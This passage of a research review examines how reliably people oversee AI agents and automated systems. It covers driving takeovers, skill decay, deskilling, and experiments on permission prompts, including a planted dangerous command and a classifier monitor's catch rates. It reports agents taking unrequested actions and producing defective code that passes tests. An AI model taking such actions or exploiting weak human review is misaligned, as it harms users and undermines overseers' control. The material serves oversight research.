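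Drivers given less time to take over do so faster but less well, according to earlier research summarised by Karimi (2025). *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* also argues that reaction time alone reveals too little, and examines how long drivers take to stabilise the car after taking over. Similarly, an organisation that judged its overseers only by how quickly they cleared requests would miss how well they handled them.

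Getting ready to act and working out what to do are separate processes. Two studies cited by Liang and colleagues found that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations. Understanding the road takes longer when there is more to understand. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone beforehand had a smaller effect than heavy traffic, adding less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level.

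Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which drivers respond better when they have more time than they need, but worse when the request to take over comes far too early. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Earlier reviewers suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least about seven seconds, and that ten seems adequate.

Average response times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions that raise the average response time also make response times vary more, so even when the average rises modestly, the slowest drivers can take much longer to respond.

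Most software agents can wait far longer than a car for a person to respond, but the driving studies gave people only seconds, so they don't show that people would use an hour if they had it. An overseer who wants to go back to sleep may spend only ten seconds on the decision.

### Interrupting one job and resuming another

A request interrupts whatever the overseer was doing and brings them back to a job they had left. Psychologists study interruption and return by stopping people mid-task, giving them something else to do, and timing how long they take to resume the first task. According to a theory by Altmann and Trafton, a person's memory of what they were about to do fades during the interruption unless they rehearse it or something reminds them.

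In 2008, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis interrupted people for up to a minute and found that they took longer to resume after longer interruptions, and after more demanding ones that left less opportunity to rehearse what they had been doing. Interruptions also make people less accurate. In 2014, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick interrupted people who were carrying out a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people continued from the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

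In these experiments the original task does not change, so people only need to remember it correctly. The overseer of an agent returns to a job that has changed, and has to update old knowledge as well as recall it. The engineer who went to bed at 10 p.m. may remember perfectly which servers were running then, but seven hours later that memory could lead them to approve the wrong deletion. Grigorev had been away from the work for far less time, and his knowledge of it was already out of date because the agent had loaded a file he did not know about. Research on resuming unchanged tasks therefore probably underestimates how long an overseer needs to catch up. Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts, may be a better guide than drivers who need three seconds.

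### When requests come months apart

Simulator sessions are too short to reproduce the months between requests that come only once or twice a year. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment on automation and can reasonably expect something to happen before they go home, unlike an engineer who has gone months without a request.

Many driving studies also call on the same person several times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already been through another takeover in the same experiment. Averages that include these later attempts therefore overstate how prepared people would be for an unexpected request. The first response in each session is the most relevant to a yearly request, but even that usually comes soon after the researchers have explained the system.

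Bailey and Scerbo found that people became less watchful over three sessions, which suggests that months with a reliable system could make them even less watchful. Three sessions are too few to show whether the decline would continue or level off, and the finding may not apply to an overseer who only waits for requests.

Simulators can also make people seem slower than they are in real work. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. That is less than half the figure from the simulator studies. The people in those cars may have been watching the road more closely than simulator volunteers who had a video to watch, so the gap does not show that real danger makes people faster.

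The people in these experiments still know how to do the task. The drivers drive in everyday life, and the students have usually just learned the simulation. So the researchers can measure what happens when a competent person loses track of the situation, but not what happens when that person has also gone a year without doing the work.

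## Studies of skills that go unused

An overseer who used to manage databases and now leaves them to an agent may forget how to do the work. Psychologists call this skill decay. To measure it, they train people, leave them without practice for a while and test them again.

### How fast skills fade

The standard reference is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports its finding that people tested less than a day after training had lost almost nothing, while performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 percent of people who have just finished training.

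The loss was larger in studies that measured accuracy (1.02 standard deviations) than in those that measured speed (0.33). Arthur and colleagues thought that learners reach their best accuracy early in training and then wrongly believe they have mastered the task. Tatel warns against comparing the two figures directly, because people can trade speed for accuracy. Someone out of practice may slow down to avoid errors, and a study that counted only errors would miss the loss. The half-lives given earlier suggest that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

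Few results in this research come from long intervals. Half of the results that Arthur and colleagues collected came from intervals of a week or less, and only 2 percent, or about four results, from more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) has far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after 13 months. In the invented formula for an overseer's accuracy, the loss is about three times as fast. However, this meta-analysis covers only skills that involve bodily movement, and an overseer's work is mostly thinking.

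Studies of workplace training report smaller losses. Wang (2010), in *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skill went unused. None of those results came from an interval longer than 180 days, so we can infer little from them about an overseer who gets one request a year.

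People learn emergency skills, like an overseer's skills, for an event that may never come. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified. A pass rate can exaggerate the loss, since a student may fail for forgetting one essential step. Boet and colleagues reported in 2011 that people kept complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. The two studies differed in skills, tests and intervals, so no single rate of decay fits all emergency skills.

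### Relearning is faster than learning

Some of the oldest experiments had the longest intervals, because the researchers used themselves as subjects. In 1906, Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then practised again for 11 days. Hill learned to type in five months of daily practice, tested himself after 25 years and did so again after 50, when he was over 80. According to Tatel, the people in these studies usually fell short of their old level on their first attempts but needed less time to regain it than they had needed to learn the skill. Psychologists call the difference savings:

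savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn).

Someone who took ten hours to learn a task and three to relearn it has savings of 70 percent.

A person who has slipped back to a beginner's performance can still relearn the skill faster than a beginner can learn it. Tatel estimates that people lose all the gains from their initial training between one year and two and a half years after it, but decades later Hill could still relearn a skill in less time than it first took. A refresher can be much shorter than the original course, so keeping a rarely used overseer in practice takes little time.

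An overseer's answer to a rare request is a first attempt, though, made before any relearning. As with repeated takeovers in driving simulators, averages over several attempts at the final test overstate how well people do the first time. The overseer therefore needs a refresher before the request arrives, or practice before answering it. An engineer whose agent can wait an hour could spend part of that time practising on a test copy of the database.

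Short refreshers do not always work. Tatel cites a 1999 study by Henik and colleagues in which simple exercises often failed to restore soldiers' skill at operating a tank's gun or missile launcher.

### Airline pilots

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Aviation rules reflect this difference. A pilot without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but may not fly by instruments after a break of more than six months.

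Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. They still flew well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed from their course in one of 48 cases. They strayed from their assigned speed in 15 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance.

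The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which none of them ever practised. They remembered how to work the older radio equipment, but seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no mistakes. Casner and colleagues observed that the serious errors came when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

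The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly all the pilots remarked that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, only 11 of the 16 checked the others, which were working, and all five who didn't check strayed from their altitude. The pilots were weaker at comparing a suspicious reading with an independent source than at noticing a problem, and an overseer still has to make that comparison after an AI's request.

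Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so they inferred the decline from the pattern of errors. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the automation does. That is plausible, but inattentive pilots may simply make more errors on the day. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, refresher training for people who oversee AI should vary the problems.

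### Endoscopists who used AI

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken a professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off others, so the 19 endoscopists still did some examinations without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

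The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of the 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

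The researchers randomised which patients had AI in the second period, but they did not randomise patients between the two periods. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The researchers had no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking, so rushed examinations might explain the fall in detection. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which can happen when an unusually good period is followed by a normal one.

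The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, the endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' objection that two other measures did not fall significantly, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by 20 percent, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the main result. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

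If the decline was real, disuse is an unlikely cause. The endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and three months is short compared with the periods in the meta-analyses. They may instead have started searching the image differently. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping, and suggest that people who rely on AI become less focused and motivated without it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less what the AI does well and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating.

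### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial used a clearer design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

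| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain in the inexperienced group almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced group, the results are compatible with anything from 24 percent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 percent higher. That range includes a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

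Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still alternating between working with and without AI when the researchers measured their performance. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI and so had little reason to rely on it.

Alternating between working with and without AI cannot be the whole explanation, because endoscopists at a Japanese hospital also did this. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of the examination rooms and found no decline in the doctors' performance without it over three years. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, masking a loss of skill.

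Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They worry that AI draws attention to trivial growths. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study did not measure. He agrees that research has not settled whether AI causes a loss of skill.

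The case for lasting loss among experienced endoscopists therefore depends on one contested study, and two others found no decline.

### Losing a skill, never learning it and being left behind

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the wasting away of a skill that a person once had, but an overseer can lack the necessary skill for other reasons. For example, an agent might ask three engineers about deleting a database. Anna managed databases for ten years but has not touched one since the agent took over. Ben started his career with agents and never learned. Carla has kept her old skill, but the agent now works with a kind of system she has never used. Anna should relearn faster than she first learned, so a refresher should help her. Ben needs a full course, and Carla needs training on the new system. A test of the old skill would reveal Anna's and Ben's problems but not Carla's.

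Most experiments that take AI away from people concern learners like Ben. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who had AI while working with an unfamiliar software library learned the library less well than those who didn't. In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse afterwards than students who had never had it. A version of the AI designed to tutor students largely avoided this harm.

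The effect can appear within minutes. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let some people use AI for 12 problems and then took it away for the last three. Those people solved fewer of the last three problems and skipped more of them than people who had worked alone throughout. Because the difference appeared so soon after the AI was removed, it probably reflects less learning and less willingness to struggle, and it cannot show that anyone lost an old skill. Unwillingness to struggle may matter as much as lost skill for an overseer, who can easily approve a hard request without working it out.

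In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI's help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often. Scores with AI also overstated how well people would do without it, so a firm that judges its overseers by the work they produce with an agent may overestimate their own skill.

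*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measured what 55 students remembered of programs they had written. Those with AI scored higher on the task (0.89 against 0.69, where 1 is a perfect score). But 48 hours later, 41 percent of them could not recall a single line of their code, compared with 4 percent of those who had worked alone. They had lost knowledge of one piece of work, which is more like being out of the loop than losing a skill. An engineer may be in the same position when an agent asks about code they wrote together two days ago.

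Not every study finds harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites one by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill, and it cautions that none of the experiments it reviews establishes a lasting loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

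Researchers have studied Carla's problem less. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that people with doctorates score about 65 percent on a test of advanced science, while the leading AI model's score rose from 39 percent in 2023 to about 94 percent in 2026. An expert who still scores 65 percent has lost no skill, but may no longer be able to tell which of the model's answers are wrong. Agents can also lead people to work outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who relies too heavily on an agent when writing in an unfamiliar programming language.

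### Whether judging needs the skill of doing

*The oversight paradox* goes further and claims that an overseer who can no longer do the work unaided cannot provide a real safeguard. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose the feel for what a contract leaves out. The article offers no direct evidence for this claim, which is too general. Many people can check a finished sudoku they could not have solved. An engineer who has forgotten the command for deleting a database can look it up, and can still find out whether any program uses the database.

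People can also keep the ability to do a task while their judgment gets worse. The airline pilots handled the aircraft well but lost track of where it was. The endoscopists in Poland still reached the far end of the bowel in about 99 percent of examinations, as before, but found fewer adenomas. A test of whether overseers can still do the work by hand could therefore miss a decline in their judgment, which matters most.

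But doing a task and judging it probably draw on much of the same knowledge. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that people with access to AI were weaker at reading and debugging code, especially when they had used the AI passively. A reviewer needs both skills. In interviews for *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals described getting worse at checking quality and at planning by hand. One physicist always checked the AI but sometimes felt self-doubt when the two disagreed. Interviews show what people believe about their skills, which may differ from how they would perform on a test.

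None of these studies tests people who kept doing a job and people who only reviewed it on the same rare decisions. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much hands-on practice an overseer needs. To judge whether an old database is safe to delete, an engineer must know which programs might depend on it, where to look for them, and that a monthly billing job shows no activity for most of the month. People usually learn such things by running systems themselves. If engineers are like the pilots, they will forget how to investigate such questions before they forget the commands, and should spend most of their practice on investigating.

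## Studies of people checking AI agents

In 2026, several research groups began to test people on the overseer's task, reading what an AI agent proposes to do and deciding whether to allow it. Most of the groups had people answer many requests in one sitting, so the results are better evidence of how people read requests than of what happens when requests are rare.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

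Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it changed Claude Code's default settings. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused the agent's actions as they came up. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

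Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command, while Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Anthropic reports how often only the tester or only the classifier caught the danger, and the rest of the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

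Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked.

Overseers might add more when the project is their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions, in which the classifier let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asked the agent to tidy up some code knows whether that included overwriting its history. The testers had less of this knowledge because they had no stake in the project they were working on.

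The testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habit, tiredness or the low-prevalence effect could explain the drop. It could also partly reflect who was answering, because the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random.

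Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands either, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they refused 3 percent of them, the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse, their d′ was about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.1 percent, their d′ was about 2.0, and their main problem was that they were too reluctant to refuse. The command was clearly dangerous, though, so it seems likely that most testers didn't read it at all.

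The company was evaluating its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose. The figure of 13.6 percent may therefore be lower than it would be for an engineer protecting a real database.

The experiment also doesn't test rare requests, because the danger was rare but the prompts were frequent. Still, its results suggest that asking less often would probably not be enough to make people reliable. Testers who met the dangerous command early had answered relatively few prompts, and about five in six still approved it. This inference is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts counted as "early", and some testers may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work.

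### What users approve in practice

Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so a perfect overseer would also approve nearly all of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

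Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without spotting any danger. Plans also differ from permission prompts in wording, timing and frequency, so the gap cannot show that people read requests more carefully when they are rarer.

Many users had stopped answering prompts even before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without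 asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files; a few reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

Anthropic also compared real sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm through actions the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions.

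These percentages don't give the risk of an ordinary session. In an invented example with 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flag 200 manual sessions and 600 auto-mode sessions. The figures above would then mean about 13 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 14 in auto mode, which removes auto mode's apparent advantage. Users also chose their mode, and some, like Kunsman at Gusto, approve actions by hand when live systems are involved, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm.

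### When bad requests are common

In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people did not do well at spotting an agent's bad requests, even though half of the requests were bad. This suggests that rarity is not the main reason why people miss them. Eighty unpaid volunteers each answered 12 requests. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copied the full invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asked to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all looked fine.

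Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The values of d′ and c below come from the pooled answers of the 20 people in each group.

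| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

Half of the requests were bad, so an overseer who minimises mistakes should have a criterion of zero. People who saw only a short description had a criterion of 0.75 and approved 73 percent of all requests. Bad requests were common in this study, so rarity cannot be the only cause of the bias towards approval. With more information, people were better at telling bad requests from good ones and more willing to refuse. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

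*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an agent asks less often. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Unrequested actions therefore made up 70 percent of those the second group reviewed, compared with 39 percent for the first.

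According to the threshold formula, the second group should have refused more of the bad requests, but it blocked 54 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for the group that decided everything. That difference could easily be chance. People with the filter averaged about 12 seconds per request, compared with 8 without it, but they didn't refuse more. Perhaps they relaxed because they knew a model was also checking. Some people may also have wanted the extra help, since most in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as a mistake.

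A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, so each person received about 11 approval requests. They approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything. Yan could not determine why, partly because the third group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". The third group felt about as much in control as the other groups, even though more unrequested actions went ahead.

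### Finding hidden mistakes in an agent's code

Approving finished work is harder than approving one command, because the mistake could be anywhere in the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people build small program features with a coding agent, in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a visible defect in another (the automatic tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem), and had a silent defect in the third (the code was wrong but passed the tests). The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

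In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. Between the rounds they saw how well their first three solutions had worked, which may have taught them to check better. But they had also had more practice by the second round, and the three kinds of task came in the same order both times, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. The share of defects fixed also varied by task, from 8 percent on the hardest to 75 percent on the billing task.

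The researchers traced how far people got with the 71 silent defects:

- In 65 cases, the person did some checking beyond the required tests.
- In 40, they checked for a problem that the task's requirements made likely.
- In 35, the check produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they fixed the defect. (People fixed two more by other routes.)

The largest drop came between the first two stages. Nearly everyone did an extra check, but it was often too general to help, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code. In the second round people did extra checks no more often than in the first, but they recognised the defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. An organisation that only confirmed that its overseers had run checks would have missed this improvement.

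More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came in the task right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, and one more success would have doubled the second. Fading alertness also doesn't explain why the second figure is so low. People fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the effect had worn off, their success should have fallen back to roughly that level. Dissanayake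 and colleagues call the result suggestive. It gives no reason to expect that catching last month's mistake will make an overseer who gets one request a month careful today.

### Confidence as a guide to checking

In the same experiment, asking overseers how sure they were would not have revealed whether they had checked a request properly. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix a silent defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the defect were hardly more confident. Average confidence did not fall significantly in the second round, after people had seen their earlier failures.

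In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence contained little information about which of their answers to trust, whether they saw the short description or the linked steps. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the linked steps. But people with the linked steps were also right more often, 80.8 percent of the time, which lowers the score by itself. Someone with that accuracy who always stated 80.8 percent confidence would score 0.155 without any idea which answers were wrong. The equivalent for the short description is 0.216. Both groups' actual scores were only slightly lower than these.

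People's confidence before the work starts is also a poor guide to whether they will notice problems. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 75 percent of 303 people felt able to spot problems with AI. When attackers had manipulated the agent and people got only a general warning, they noticed anything odd in about 9 percent of cases.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the one they fixed. Comparing different people's ratings revealed little, since someone who always gives high ratings is not necessarily more careful. People might also rate themselves less honestly at work, where a low rating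 could get them into trouble.

The time people spend on a task is harder to misjudge. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference in time spent looking was probably smaller. When people found the defect, they also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62 percent against 43), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and eye movements did not reliably indicate whether they had found it. A short time can rule out a proper check. An engineer who approves the deletion of a database after five seconds, for example, cannot have looked for programs that still use it. A long time does not prove that someone checked properly, because they may have been doing something else.

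### Requests that come only rarely

No study seems to have measured how well people answer an agent that asks them only rarely. Like most of the mathematical models, research on when agents should ask tends to assume that the answers will be good. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents ask for missing information, uses a language model to play the human and return the correct answer to every relevant question. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats asking a person as a drawback that the agent must weigh against the risk of a mistake. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), simulated people become more likely to approve with each prompt, but at rates that the researchers assumed. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested 48 real people with an agent that stopped for confirmation partway through its work. Their main findings were that this took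 14 percent less time than checking only at the end, and that 81 percent of people preferred it.

One reason for the gap may be that most agents still involve people often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, which found that 68 percent run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary.

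The closest evidence from real work comes from customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. An AI agent handled standard chats for some randomly chosen workers and handed a chat over to them when it could not solve the problem or the customer became upset. These workers could also step in unprompted, and they still handled all other chats, more than 90 percent of the total.

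Human help preserved service quality when the agent had a technical problem, but it was less effective when the agent handed over an upset customer. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find out what was wrong or offer solutions. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own initiative, did better. The researchers think that by the time the agent called for help, the customer's frustration had often gone too far to repair. Pay may also have mattered. Workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, but the company paid for the agent's chats according to how many there were, regardless of who finished them.

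These workers answered customers all day, which kept their skills in use, and they could follow the agent's chats as they happened. Their results therefore don't show how disuse or long gaps between requests affect judgement. The results do suggest that even a practised person may give a poor answer if the request comes too late or if nobody rewards good answers.

Researchers could use Anthropic's method to test the effect of rarity directly. One group of testers would answer prompts throughout the session, while another would let the agent work alone and receive a single dangerous request at the end. If the true catch rates were 17 and 30 percent, about 165 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, far fewer than Anthropic hired. Testing gaps of weeks or months would take much longer. The researchers would also have to keep the testers from guessing the purpose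 of the single request.

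## Case reports of automated systems handing a decision to a person

Investigators and historians have recorded a few cases outside the laboratory in which an automated system left a grave decision to a person. The four below differ widely in what the system signalled, how long the person had to decide and how well prepared they were.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided road in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights flashed and its two stop arms extended, signals that require approaching drivers to stop under Texas law. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. Once stopped, the taxi sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The taxi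 drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind the taxi did the same. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported these facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

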